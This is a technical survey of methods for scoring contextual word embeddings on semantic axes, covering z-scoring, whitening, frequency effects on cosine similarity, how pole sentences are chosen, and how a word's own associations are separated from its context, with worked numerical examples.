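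A large dimension with nearly the same value for every word would raise all cosines without much affecting which pairs look most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much the largest dimension matters by removing it and comparing the new cosines with the old ones. The new cosines explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the old for word2vec, but only 4.6 per cent for layer 11 of BERT and 21.3 per cent for layer 12. One dimension therefore largely determined which words looked similar in those two layers, both of which are included in the vectors that Lucy and colleagues use.

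These dimensions seem to have little to do with meaning. Setting them to zero barely changed the words that GPT-2 and XLNet predicted, although the mismatch between their effect on cosine similarity and their effect on predictions was milder in BERT. Their values depend heavily on whether a word piece is a full stop or comes first in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two pieces in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pieces elsewhere.

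### Why a score of 0 is not neutral

Subtracting one pole from the other removes whatever the two poles share, so it might seem to solve the problem. It solves only half of it. Let $\mu$ be the average vector of all word occurrences, and write the poles as $P=\mu+p$ and $T=\mu+t$. The axis is then $P-T=p-t$, and $\mu$ has disappeared. The word being scored, $x=\mu+e$, still contains it:

$$x\cdot(P-T)=\mu\cdot(P-T)+e\cdot(P-T)$$

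Only the second term depends on the word. The first is a constant offset, which is 0 only if the average vector is perpendicular to the axis.

Suppose the average vector is (10, 0, 0) and the poles are (10.5, 1, 0) and (9.5, −1, 0). The axis is (1, 2, 0), and four vectors score as follows:

| Vector | Axis score | Score after subtracting the average from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0) | 0.53 | 0.89 |
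| (10, 0, 1) | 0.44 | 0 |
| (10, −1, 0) | 0.36 | −0.89 |
| (10, 0, 10) | 0.32 | 0 |

The third vector is closer to the second pole (cosine 1.00) than to the first (0.98), but its axis score is still positive. The first three vectors have the same length, so the offset adds the same amount to each score and can't change their order. The fourth vector is longer, so the offset adds less to its score. It therefore scores below (10, −1, 0), even though it leans towards neither pole.

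With uncorrected vectors, a researcher can compare the scores of vectors of equal length on one axis, but can't treat 0 as the boundary between the poles. Scaling every vector to length 1 first doesn't help, because cosine similarity already divides by length.

### Z-scoring

Z-scoring rescales each dimension by its mean and standard deviation in a reference sample. The researcher first collects the vectors of many word occurrences, then calculates the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each dimension $i$. Every vector in the study, including those of the seed words, then goes through the same formula:

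$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Lucy and colleagues take their means and standard deviations from about 370,000 words of Wikipedia.

Suppose a dominant dimension has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, while an ordinary one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An occurrence with the values 14 and 0.5 has a z-score of 1 in both, so the two dimensions now count equally.

The two steps affect an axis score in different ways. The mean cancels out of the axis, since

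$$\frac{P_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}-\frac{T_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}=\frac{P_i-T_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the offset and changes only the embedding of the word being scored. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a few dimensions from dominating the result, and changes both the word's embedding and the axis.

After z-scoring, a score of 0 means that a word differs from the average of the reference sample only in ways unrelated to the axis. This is clearer than what 0 meant before, but it depends on the sample. The same mention of a surgeon could score above 0 on an axis from careless to careful if the sample comes from internet forums, and below 0 if it comes from medical textbooks. Words very close to the average are also hard to score, because their z-scored vectors are short and small accidental differences can greatly change their direction.

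Timkey and van Schijndel tested the correction on 4,577 word pairs, drawn from four collections, that people had rated for similarity. Z-scoring improved the agreement between cosines and ratings in nearly every layer of every model, except BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary greatly from word to word. Another method, which removes the mean and the seven directions with the most variance, generally worked well, but cosines from the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly with the ratings.

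The ratings were for words without context, so Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences before comparing them. Their results don't directly show that z-scoring improves comparisons between single mentions, but Lucy and colleagues report that z-scoring made their contextual axes more consistent.

### Whitening

Z-scoring treats each dimension separately. If two dimensions nearly always rise and fall together, they still count twice. Whitening removes such correlations too. In the version that *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applies to sentence vectors, the researcher subtracts the average vector and then computes the covariance matrix $C$, a table of how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. The next step is to factor this matrix as $C=UDU^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are new directions at right angles to one another, and $D$ contains the variance along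 each. Each vector then becomes

$$\hat{x}=(x-\mu)\,U D^{-1/2}$$

Multiplying by $U$ expresses the vector in the new directions, and multiplying by $D^{-1/2}$ divides each coordinate by the standard deviation in that direction. The resulting coordinates all have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

If two z-scored dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, the direction in which both rise together has a variance of 1.9, and the direction in which one rises while the other falls has a variance of 0.1. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) have a cosine of 0.95 before whitening and 0.57 after it, because whitening magnifies their difference along the second direction, where vectors usually differ little.

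Magnifying directions with very little variance is also risky because they may contain mostly noise. A common remedy is to drop the directions with the least variance. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes whitening with reduced dimensionality, and notes that it saves storage and often improves searches for related text.

Whitening also needs far more data than z-scoring. For vectors of 3,072 numbers, z-scoring requires estimating 3,072 means and as many standard deviations, while whitening requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 4.7 million distinct entries. If the sample has fewer texts than dimensions, for example a few hundred, it has no variance in some directions, so full whitening would divide by zero, though z-scoring is still possible.

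### Which encoders need a correction

The early studies examined models that were not trained to produce comparable vectors. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested nineteen encoders, about half of them trained for comparison by cosine. It measured how well cosine and eighteen other similarity measures reproduced the labels on seven collections of sentence pairs.

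How much the best alternative to cosine helped depended mainly on the share of total variance in the single largest dimension. It improved the rank correlation with the labels by an average of only 0.001 on the ten encoders where that share was below 1 per cent, compared with 0.055 on the nine crowded encoders. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41 per cent of its variance in one dimension and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

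Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, the correlation between cosine and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had little effect, so the improvement didn't come merely from having fewer dimensions. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, presumably because those directions carried useful information.

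An encoder's training only roughly predicts whether its embeddings will be crowded or well spread. E5-Mistral's embeddings were crowded even though it was trained for cosine similarity, while multilingual BERT's were well spread without such training. The largest dimension's share of the variance is easy to calculate before choosing a correction. However, all the tests compared pairs of short texts, so we can't infer from them how much a correction would improve an axis score.

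### Can training make cosines arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that training may not determine the cosines between a model's embeddings at all. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for simple recommendation models, which predict a viewer's interest in a film from the dot product of two vectors.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a viewer has the vector (3, 2). The predicted interest is 5 for the first film and 1 for the second. If we divide the second number in each film's vector by ten and multiply the viewer's second number by ten, the films become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the viewer becomes (3, 20). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films rises from 0 to 0.98.

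Whether training allows such rescaling depends on how it penalises large numbers. In Steck and colleagues' analysis, a common penalty on the product of the two sets of vectors permits any rescaling. In an extreme case, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different films a cosine of 0. Another common penalty applies to each set separately and gives a unique solution, but nothing guarantees that its cosines match people's sense of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but don't demonstrate this.

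Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training forces every film's vector to have length 1, the model can't freely rescale a dimension, because that would generally change the vectors' lengths. The proof fails in some special cases. For example, if the two film vectors above are first scaled to length 1, rescaling their dimensions can turn them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. Such cases disappear once there are enough films with sufficiently varied vectors, so the argument holds for most realistic models.

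Bouhsine concedes that scaling vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, and Steck and colleagues recommend training for cosine. They mostly agree, and the practical question is how a particular encoder was trained. Not all sentence encoders are safe, although Bouhsine counts them among the safe cases. Reimers and Gurevych trained one version of Sentence-BERT on sentence pairs using a classifier, without constraining the length of the vectors.

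Z-scoring makes cosine similarity independent of each dimension's scale. If a model multiplies a dimension by ten, the dimension's standard deviation also grows tenfold, so the z-scores stay the same. Whitening also cancels any reversible linear mixing of the dimensions. Both methods give every dimension or direction equal weight, which is a convention, and some of those dimensions or directions may be irrelevant to meaning.

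### Frequent words look less similar than they are

Word frequency can also distort cosines. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reported that static vectors of similarly frequent words lie closer together than their meanings warrant. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that in BERT, cosine instead understates the similarity of frequent words.

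Zhou and colleagues used more than 5,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences, and the researchers treated a cosine above 0.8 as a prediction that it did. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged that 54 per cent had the same meaning, but only 25 per cent had a cosine above 0.8. More frequent words still tended to have lower cosines after the researchers accounted for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether its form was identical in both sentences.

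Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that frequent words occupy more space. For each of 39,621 words, they found the smallest sphere containing the vectors of ten occurrences. The sphere's radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. When a word's occurrences are more spread out, more of them fall below any fixed similarity threshold. They prove a version of this argument only in two dimensions, and the argument doesn't explain why two occurrences of the same frequent word have a low cosine.

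Adding word frequency to cosine as a predictor of human similarity ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3 to 44.6 per cent. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) instead proposes changing the cosine formula, reducing the vector length in the denominator by an amount that depends on the word's frequency. This raises the cosine of frequent words. A survey, *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), accepts this as an effective solution.

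The remedy would do less for axis scores, because reducing a word's length in the formula multiplies all its scores by the same factor. This changes how the word compares with other words, but not the signs of its scores or which axes it scores highest on. A researcher comparing two sets of mentions of the same word doesn't need a frequency correction between them, because the word's frequency in the training data is the same for both.

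### How far scores depend on the encoder

Nastase and Merlo found that the average vector of a sentence and the vector of its opening marker can be close together in one encoder and nearly at right angles in another, such as Electra. To find out whether vectors at right angles store information differently, they trained a small network on one kind of vector and tested it on the other. The network's task was to recognise how a sentence is built from phrases, using 4,004 sentences with fourteen patterns. With Electra, it worked well on both kinds, so the two vectors evidently encoded phrase structure in much the same way despite their low cosine. A fixed offset between the two vectors could produce this result, since raw cosines include such offsets.

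In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on semantic axes among six vision-language encoders, which place images and text in the same space. The images showed 4,950 plain grey objects from ten categories, such as chairs, jars and cars, each from eight angles. Each axis ran between the text vectors of two opposite adjectives. They ranked the objects in each category by their scores on each axis and measured agreement as the average rank correlation between pairs of encoders, where 1 means identical rankings.

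| Type of axis | Example | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | tall–short | 0.44 |
| Style | modern–traditional | 0.36 |
| Irrelevant to shape | loud–quiet | 0.14 |
| Random directions | none | about 0 |

The encoders agree much more on the style axes than on the irrelevant ones, so they represent style somewhat similarly. But the average correlation for style axes is weak, at 0.36, and even geometric axes, which describe visible properties such as tall–short, average only 0.44. Limited camera angles explain part of the disagreement. Correcting for them raises the averages to 0.46 for style axes and 0.55 for geometric axes.

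Bux and colleagues also tried replacing each axis with the vector of a single adjective. Agreement on style fell to 0.27 and agreement on irrelevant adjectives rose to 0.21, which reduced the gap from 0.23 to 0.06. They attribute this to the component that all text vectors share, which the subtraction in each axis removes. The objects' vectors keep their own shared component, but it doesn't affect the results because these vectors all have length 1 and the study uses only rankings within each encoder.

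Agreement also depended on the objects. On the luxurious–cheap axis it was 0.47 for jars but only 0.10 for bookshelves, below the average for irrelevant adjectives. Encoders tended to agree when the objects in a category varied strongly along the axis. Bux and colleagues collected no human ratings, so even high agreement could reflect shared biases from similar training data. With agreement as low as it was for bookshelves, two of these encoders would probably rank the same bookshelves from cheap to luxurious in largely different orders.

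## Choosing the sentences from which the poles are built

A contextual model gives "beautiful" a different vector in every sentence, so a researcher who has picked the seed words still has to choose which sentences to take their vectors from. Many randomly chosen sentences suit a word and its antonym equally well. For example, "ugly" could replace "beautiful" in "The house on the corner is beautiful", but it would be odd in "Visitors come every spring to admire the beautiful gardens". Lucy and colleagues used BERT to find sentences like the second, and built their poles from them.

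### From WordNet to a hundred sentences

WordNet records synonyms and antonyms, and also links adjectives with related meanings through a relation called "similar to". Lucy and colleagues build each axis from a pair of antonyms, adding each antonym's synonyms and similar adjectives to its pole. They leave out acronyms, which are often ambiguous, and keep an axis only if each pole has at least three adjectives with a GloVe vector. This leaves 723 axes, with an average of 9.63 adjectives per pole.

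For each adjective, they draw up to 1,000 sentences from a copy of Wikipedia dated 21 December 2021, skipping very short sentences and those of more than 150 tokens. They then select sentences as follows:

1. Hide the adjective and let BERT-base predict the missing word.
2. Note the probabilities that BERT gives to the adjective's synonyms and antonyms, and average each group.
3. Drop the sentence if the average for the antonyms is higher than the average for the synonyms.
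4. Sort the remaining sentences by the average for the synonyms and keep the top 100.

The limit of 100 seems to apply to a whole pole, not to each adjective, because a footnote discusses poles where every selected sentence contains the same adjective. The researchers then put the adjective back into its sentence and compute its embedding from BERT's last four layers. In the best version, they also z-score these embeddings before averaging them into a pole.

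Suppose BERT gives these average probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence | "beautiful", "lovely" | "ugly", "hideous" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house on the corner is ___. | 0.012 | 0.015 | dropped |
| It was a strangely ___ face. | 0.060 | 0.055 | kept, ranked first |
| Visitors come every spring to admire the ___ gardens. | 0.050 | 0.0001 | kept, ranked second |

The sentence about the face fits both poles almost equally well but still ranks above the one about the gardens, because the final ranking ignores the antonyms. Sorting by the difference between the two averages, or by their ratio, would reverse the order and might suit the purpose better, though a ratio could also favour sentences in which every adjective is improbable.

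Masked prediction can also help with words that have several meanings. For "green" as the opposite of "experienced", a sentence about a green recruit should rank well because "inexperienced" fits the gap, while one about a green door should rank poorly. If few of the 1,000 sentences use "green" to mean "inexperienced", the pole will be built mostly from sentences with other adjectives.

Selecting the sentences takes at most about 14 hours on one graphics card. BERT needed about an hour to fill the gaps in a million sentences, and there are up to about 14 million to check, given 723 axes with two poles each and an average of 9.63 adjectives per pole. Embedding the selected sentences takes less than half an hour at the speed that Lucy and colleagues report.

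### Leaving one adjective out

To test an axis, Lucy and colleagues remove one adjective, rebuild the axis from the others, and check which end the missing adjective is closer to. If they remove "lovely" from the beautiful–ugly axis, it should score above 0 on the rebuilt axis, while "hideous" should score below 0. For a pole with adjectives $l_1,\dots,l_n$ at the positive end and $r_1,\dots,r_m$ at the negative end, the consistency values are

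$$C_l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(l_i,V_{-l_i}),\qquad C_r=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(r_j,V_{-r_j})$$

where $V_{-l_i}$ is the axis built without $l_i$, and each contextual adjective is represented by the average of its embeddings. An axis counts as consistent if neither value is negative.

| Embeddings | Average $C$ | Consistent axes | Share of 723 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 | 70% |
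| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 | 54% |
| BERT, random sentences, z-scored | 0.111 | 468 | 65% |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 | 60% |
| BERT, selected sentences, z-scored | 0.133 | 512 | 71% |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for average $C$ are ±0.006 or ±0.007. The best version has a significantly higher average $C$ than both GloVe and z-scored random sentences, but it produces only nine more consistent axes than GloVe, which needs no sentences. Z-scoring GloVe slightly lowered its average $C$, to 0.098.

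Z-scoring increases the number of consistent axes more than sentence selection does. It adds 75 with random sentences and 76 with selected ones, while selection adds 43 without z-scoring and 44 with it. One likely reason is that uncorrected scores have a constant offset, which shifts the scores of the adjectives at both ends of an axis in the same direction. If the adjectives at both ends score above 0, $C$ is negative at one end and the axis is not consistent.

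The correction also shortens the vectors, which can raise their cosines with the axis even if the adjectives are no easier to sort. Comparing the two z-scored versions is therefore a safer way to judge sentence selection. Between them, $C$ rises from 0.111 to 0.133, a modest improvement.

A cosine of 0.133 is also small in absolute terms. It corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, where 90 means no relation, and only about 1.8 per cent of the vector's squared length lies along the axis. A low value is partly expected, since "lovely" differs from other words in many ways besides its contrast with "ugly". But the axis captures only a weak tendency, and a single adjective could easily score toward the wrong pole.

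Axes can also pass by chance. If all the adjectives were random vectors, each pole would have a positive $C$ half the time. Because the two poles' results are correlated, both would pass about 30 per cent of the time, and around 220 of the 723 axes would count as consistent. A pole also passes when all its selected sentences contain the same adjective. There is then no other adjective to test it against, so Lucy and colleagues set $C$ to 0, which counts as consistent under their definition.

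Even the best version fails on 211 axes. With GloVe, many of the worst axes involve directions, such as east–west, right–left and left-handed–right-handed. The BERT versions also do poorly on these, and on lower-class–upper-class. Lucy and colleagues suggest that directions may be hard to learn from text alone. The selection method may also find few sentences that distinguish the poles, because almost any sentence about the east side of a town would suit the west side too. A researcher studying social class should therefore test that axis before using it, however well the whole set does on average.

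### What a consistent axis can still get wrong

The selection and the test are not independent. The method favours sentences where several synonyms fit the same gap, which probably makes the synonyms' embeddings more alike. Poles whose words are alike score higher on the test, so $C$ would probably improve somewhat even if the poles represented their concepts no better. Better evidence comes from the study of occupations, where three student annotators also ranked the results of the z-scored, selected version highest.

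Selected sentences can also bring their subject matter into the axis. If the sentences for "beautiful" are mostly about gardens and those for "ugly" are mostly about fights, the difference between the poles will include the difference between gardens and fights. An ugly garden could then score closer to "beautiful" than it should. Averaging 100 sentences reduces random differences but not systematic ones like this. The leave-one-out test would not detect the problem, because the sentences for "lovely" are probably about gardens as well.

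BERT's associations affect which sentences qualify. If BERT readily predicts "beautiful" and "lovely" in sentences about women but not in sentences about men, the selected sentences will mostly be about women, and the axis may partly measure gender. Antoniak and Mimno found the same risk in seed words, but it is harder to notice here because nobody chose the sentences by hand. Reading a sample of the 100 sentences at each pole is a quick precaution.

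The adjectives also cause problems, because Lucy and colleagues use WordNet 3.0, which was last updated in 2006, and some of its synonyms and antonyms may be out of date. It lists "gross" and "fat" as similar, which could build prejudice into an axis about disgust. It also lists "androgynous" and "bisexual" as similar, which conflates gender with sexuality.

BERT can fill the gap only with a single word piece, so the method judges sentences using only the common adjectives that BERT doesn't split into several pieces. Sentences containing the other adjectives can still be chosen. If no word at one of the poles is in BERT's vocabulary, Lucy and colleagues use random sentences for that axis instead.

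They also treat Wikipedia as the norm for what adjectives mean. When they later scored posts from online forums, they deliberately kept the Wikipedia axes so that they could compare the forums with more typical usage. But a community may use an adjective in a sense that is rare in an encyclopaedia. A score on a clean–dirty axis shows where a forum's words fall between the Wikipedia senses of "clean" and "dirty", which may differ from what the forum's members mean by those words.

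### Fixing the meaning with dictionary sentences

The sentences can also come from a dictionary. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) builds each pole from one sense of a word, so "right" as the opposite of "left" and "right" as the opposite of "wrong" belong to different axes. WordNet has more than 6,000 pairs of opposite senses, and 1,763 of them have example sentences for both senses. Engler and colleagues take the word's BERT embedding from its example sentence, or average the embeddings if there are several sentences. They report that more sentences give a more stable pole, but that one suitable sentence is usually enough.

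SensePOLAR does not score a word by its cosine with each axis. Instead, it looks for a set of ratings $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that rebuild the word's embedding $x$ from all the axes $a_1,\dots,a_n$ together:

$$x=p_1a_1+p_2a_2+\dots+p_na_n$$

With 1,763 axes and only 768 numbers in the embedding, many sets of ratings would rebuild the embedding, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. A rating on one axis therefore depends on which other axes are in the set, so it cannot be read as an axis score. For example, if $x=(0,1)$ and the axes are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the cosine between $x$ and $(1,0)$ is 0. But the only way to rebuild $x$ is −1 times $(1,0)$ plus 1 times $(1,1)$, so $x$ gets a rating of −1 on an axis to which it is perpendicular.

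Engler and colleagues checked whether the method can tell the senses of "right" apart by ranking all the axes by the size of their ratings:

| Axis | "he went to the right" | "his argument is right" | "film rights" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left–right (direction) | 1st | 38th | 32nd |
| wrong–right (correctness) | 44th | 1st | 291st |
| wrong–right (lawfulness) | 55th | 27th | 9th |

The matching axis ranks first in two of the three contexts. In the third, "film rights", the matching lawfulness axis ranks ninth, far above its rank in the other two. This is a fairly easy test, because "right" is a seed word on all three axes.

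Engler and colleagues also asked people to choose the five axes that best fit a word from a list of ten, which combined SensePOLAR's top five with five random axes from the bottom half of its ranking. People's choices included SensePOLAR's top axis 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In another experiment, people saw only a word's top ten axes and its ratings, and had to say which of two senses the word had. They were right about 95 per cent of the time, but the researchers had picked the examples by hand, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary words.

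Dictionary sentences have faults that researchers have to find by hand. The example for "correct" is "the right answer", which doesn't contain the word. The example for "undock" is "we docked at noon", which belongs to the opposite pole. WordNet also splits meanings very finely, with five sense pairs for wet–dry. Engler and colleagues found that rare senses and poor examples can produce bad results.

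Dictionary examples use a word in the intended sense, but their contexts don't necessarily exclude its opposite, so an example can still be a poor choice by the standard of Lucy and colleagues. One sentence for the direction sense of "right" describes a strange sound coming from the right side, where "left" would fit equally well.

### Newer encoders without sentences

In *ADAPTIVE AXES*, Zeng, Jin and Voigt (2024) repeated the leave-one-out test on the same word lists with two newer text encoders, giving each the adjectives alone. UAE-large-v1, a further-trained version of BERT-large, produced 603 consistent axes with an average $C$ of 0.120. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is based on a much larger language model, produced 712 with an average of 0.153.

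Both encoders produce far more than the 512 consistent axes obtained from selected sentences, although UAE's axes pass by smaller margins on average, with a mean $C$ below BERT's 0.133. The comparison changes the model and removes the sentences at the same time, so we can't tell whether selected sentences would also improve the newer encoders. Still, a researcher with a good text encoder can get consistent axes without searching Wikipedia.

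Zeng and colleagues also tried removing unsuitable words from the poles. One WordNet pole contains "animal", "bodily", "carnal" and "somatic", and its opposite runs from "intellectual" to "psychogenic". Four ways of pruning such lists gave these results with UAE:

| Pruning method | Average $C$ | Consistent axes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 603 |
| Maximise the distance between the poles | 0.148 | 641 |
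| Maximise the cosine distance between the poles | 0.141 | 620 |
| Ask a language model to trim the lists | 0.107 | 537 |
| Drop words that matter little to a classifier separating the poles | 0.106 | 522 |

Pushing the poles apart helps on a test of how well they separate, so the rise to 641 is weak evidence that the pruned axes measure their concepts better. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency reflects only an encoder's ability to separate contrasting terms, and that there is still no clear measure of whether an axis is meaningful.

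Text encoders can also embed whole phrases, which is impossible with masked prediction of a single word piece. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 13 new axes for particular subjects, such as one from "open markets, free trade" to "trade barriers, protectionism". These axes avoid WordNet's dated vocabulary, but the choice of contrasts depends on GPT-4.

Other studies also don't select sentences. *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (2022) averages BERT embeddings over a word's occurrences on Reddit and keeps a pair of antonyms only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, which leaves 972 pairs. Lucy and colleagues try to reduce the closeness of opposites, but this paper uses it to pick the most general pairs, such as conventional–unconventional over conventional–nuclear.

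Bux and colleagues encode adjectives on their own, and *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) builds axes from ten antonym pairs, also without sentences. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) places every word in the same four prompts. Because the prompts are identical at both poles, much of what they contribute should cancel when one pole is subtracted from the other, so sentence topics such as gardens and fights cannot enter the axis. But the prompts do not indicate which meaning of a word like "green" is intended.

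## Separating a word's own associations from those of its context

Suppose a researcher scores "nurse" in the sentence "The nurse ignored the patient's calls" on an axis from uncaring to caring, and the score is well above 0. The nurse in this sentence isn't caring, so the score probably reflects what the encoder learned about nurses from its training text. A contextual embedding mixes a word's learned associations with information from the sentence, and the axis score doesn't show how much comes from each.

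Separating a word's own associations from those of its context matters whenever a researcher compares texts. If the associations a model has learned for a word dominate its score, "nurses" will score nearly the same in a newspaper that admires nurses as in one that despises them.

### Hiding the word from the encoder

Field and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, measured how much the word itself contributes by hiding it. They started from a lexicon of more than 20,000 words that people had rated for power, sentiment and agency, and embedded the words' occurrences in 42,306 film plot summaries. In one version, BERT processed the sentences unchanged. In the other, they replaced the word with a mask, so that its vector had to come from the surrounding words. They trained a regression model on the averaged vectors of 16,007 words, then measured how well its predictions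 correlated with the ratings of 2,000 other words:

| | Power | Sentiment | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word visible | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Word hidden | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

They also tried a direction that works much like a semantic axis, built from pairs of similar words with opposite ratings, such as "timid" and "resourceful". Its correlations fell further, from 0.65–0.71 to 0.41–0.47.

The drop shows that the word itself accounts for a good part of the score. The remaining correlation reflects more than what the sentences describe, because BERT uses the vector at a hidden position to predict the missing word. In "The ___ took the patient's temperature", that vector may well resemble the vector for "nurse".

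Whether a word's learned associations help or do harm depends on whether they fit the text. Field and Tsvetkov first used US news articles to rank the 20 people whom *Forbes* magazine had named the most powerful of 2016. With the regression model, BERT's scores correlated with the magazine's ranking at 0.38 when the names were visible and 0.17 when they were hidden, though neither correlation was statistically significant. They then used articles about one allegation of sexual harassment in the #MeToo movement to test whether the scores identified the person whom annotators had judged more powerful in each of 383 pairs. Hiding the names raised the regression model's accuracy from 41.8 to 49.6 per cent, and that of the axis-like direction from 49.3 to 59.0 per cent.

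Field and Tsvetkov's explanation is that the articles portray traditionally powerful men as losing power, while BERT's training text probably portrayed them as powerful. Hiding the names reduces this problem, but the best result is still barely above the 58.0 per cent they got by counting how often the articles mention each person.

Zeng and colleagues tested the same idea on single sentences. They had language models write sentences using a word with either its usual emotional tone or an unusual one. "Abandon", for example, is negative in a sentence about a loved one leaving, but positive in one about leaving a toxic relationship. Predictions from BERT-large's vector for the word correlated with the intended tone at 0.62 for usual uses and 0.39 for unusual ones. Predictions from the surrounding text alone, encoded with UAE, correlated at 0.64 for usual uses and 0.58 for unusual ones. UAE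 had further training, so some of the improvement may come from the encoder, but that would not explain why BERT's predictions were so much less accurate for unusual uses.

### Three hundred occupations

Lucy and colleagues first tested their contextual axes on a case where a word and its context should agree. They collected 300 occupations from Wikipedia's lists, in 11 categories ranging in size from 3 (mathematics and statistics) to 48 (entertainment). They took the sentences that mention each occupation from its Wikipedia page, 3,015 in all, and averaged the embeddings of the mentions into one vector per occupation. They then looked for the poles closest to each category, using only axes that had passed the leave-one-out test.

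With z-scored embeddings and selected sentences, most of the top poles make sense. Sports occupations are closest to "spry, gymnastic, sporty", and writing occupations to "creative, fanciful, fictive". Government occupations are closest to "amenable, answerable, responsible", followed by "policy-making, political, governmental".

To compare this version with the four others, Lucy and colleagues asked three students to rank all five methods for every category by how closely each method's top three poles related to the occupations. The students did not see the methods' names. A rank of 1 is best, and a method with no advantage would average 3.

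| Method | Mean rank | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, selected sentences, z-scored | 1.97 | 1.67–2.27 |
| BERT, random sentences, z-scored | 2.64 | 2.18–3.10 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 3.33 | 2.86–3.81 |
| GloVe | 3.49 | 2.99–3.98 |
| BERT, random sentences | 3.58 | 3.15–4.01 |

The best contextual axes clearly beat GloVe. Their lead over z-scored axes from random sentences is less certain because the intervals overlap slightly. Without z-scoring, contextual axes do about as badly as GloVe. Some of the students found the task difficult, and for some categories the methods produced similar axes in a different order. Agreement among the students was fair, with Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings) averaging 0.629 over this experiment and the next.

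The test can't separate a word's own associations from those of its context, because the two are similar. A page about nurses describes what nurses do, and BERT already associates much of that with the word "nurse". An encoder that ignored the context could still do well on the test.

### Replacing every occupation with "person"

Lucy and colleagues therefore replaced every occupation with the word "person" and repeated the experiment. The sentence defining a mathematician begins "A person is someone who uses an extensive knowledge of mathematics". The word is the same in every sentence, so any difference between categories must come from the context. They chose a very common word because earlier studies had found that the vectors of common words contain more information about their context.

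The top poles were much the same for every category because "person" has strong associations of its own. The useful measure was how far each category's score differed from a typical score for "person".

Suppose, for example, that "person" has an overall average of 0.30 on an axis from inhuman to human and 0.02 on an axis from clumsy to athletic. In sentences about sports occupations, it averages 0.31 and 0.08. If we rank the axes by score, "human" comes first for sport, as it would for most other categories. If we rank them by the change from the overall average, "athletic" comes first, because its score rises by 0.06 while the score for "human" rises by only 0.01.

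Lucy and colleagues estimate the typical score by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated random samples from the data. For sport, with 24 occupations, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Average the "person" vectors from each occupation's page, which gives one vector per occupation.
2. Draw 24 such vectors at random from all the categories, and average their cosines with the axis.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times to get the typical score and its random variation.
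4. Compare the average for the 24 sports occupations with the typical score.

To make the comparison fair, Lucy and colleagues draw as many vectors as the category contains, since an average over 3 occupations varies much more by chance than one over 48. They then keep the axes with the largest differences, provided that a one-sample t-test gives a p-value below 0.001.

The t-test may be too lenient. If it treats the 1,000 resampled averages as 1,000 separate observations, even a trivial difference will count as significant. Suppose the averages have a mean of 0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.010, and the category scores 0.052. The category is only a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean, but the test statistic would be 0.002 ÷ (0.010/√1000), or about 6.3, far beyond the threshold. It would be safer to count how many of the 1,000 averages are at least as far from the typical score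 as the category is.

The table shows the top pole for five categories before and after the replacement. "More" and "less" describe the change from the typical score for "person".

| Category | Occupation named | Occupation replaced by "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | enumerable, calculable | more enumerable, calculable |
| Government | answerable, responsible | more respectful, deferential |
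| Sports | spry, gymnastic, sporty | less answerable, responsible |
| Health | unhealthy, pathologic | more confirmable, empirical |
| Agriculture | drifting, mobile, unsettled | more boneless, deboned |

Lucy and colleagues acknowledge that these poles are less intuitive than the earlier ones. "Spry, gymnastic, sporty" still ranks third for sport, but "boneless" is a strange description of a farm worker. "Less responsible" is also easy to misread, since "person" in the sports sentences is still closer to "responsible" than to "irresponsible", though by a smaller margin than usual.

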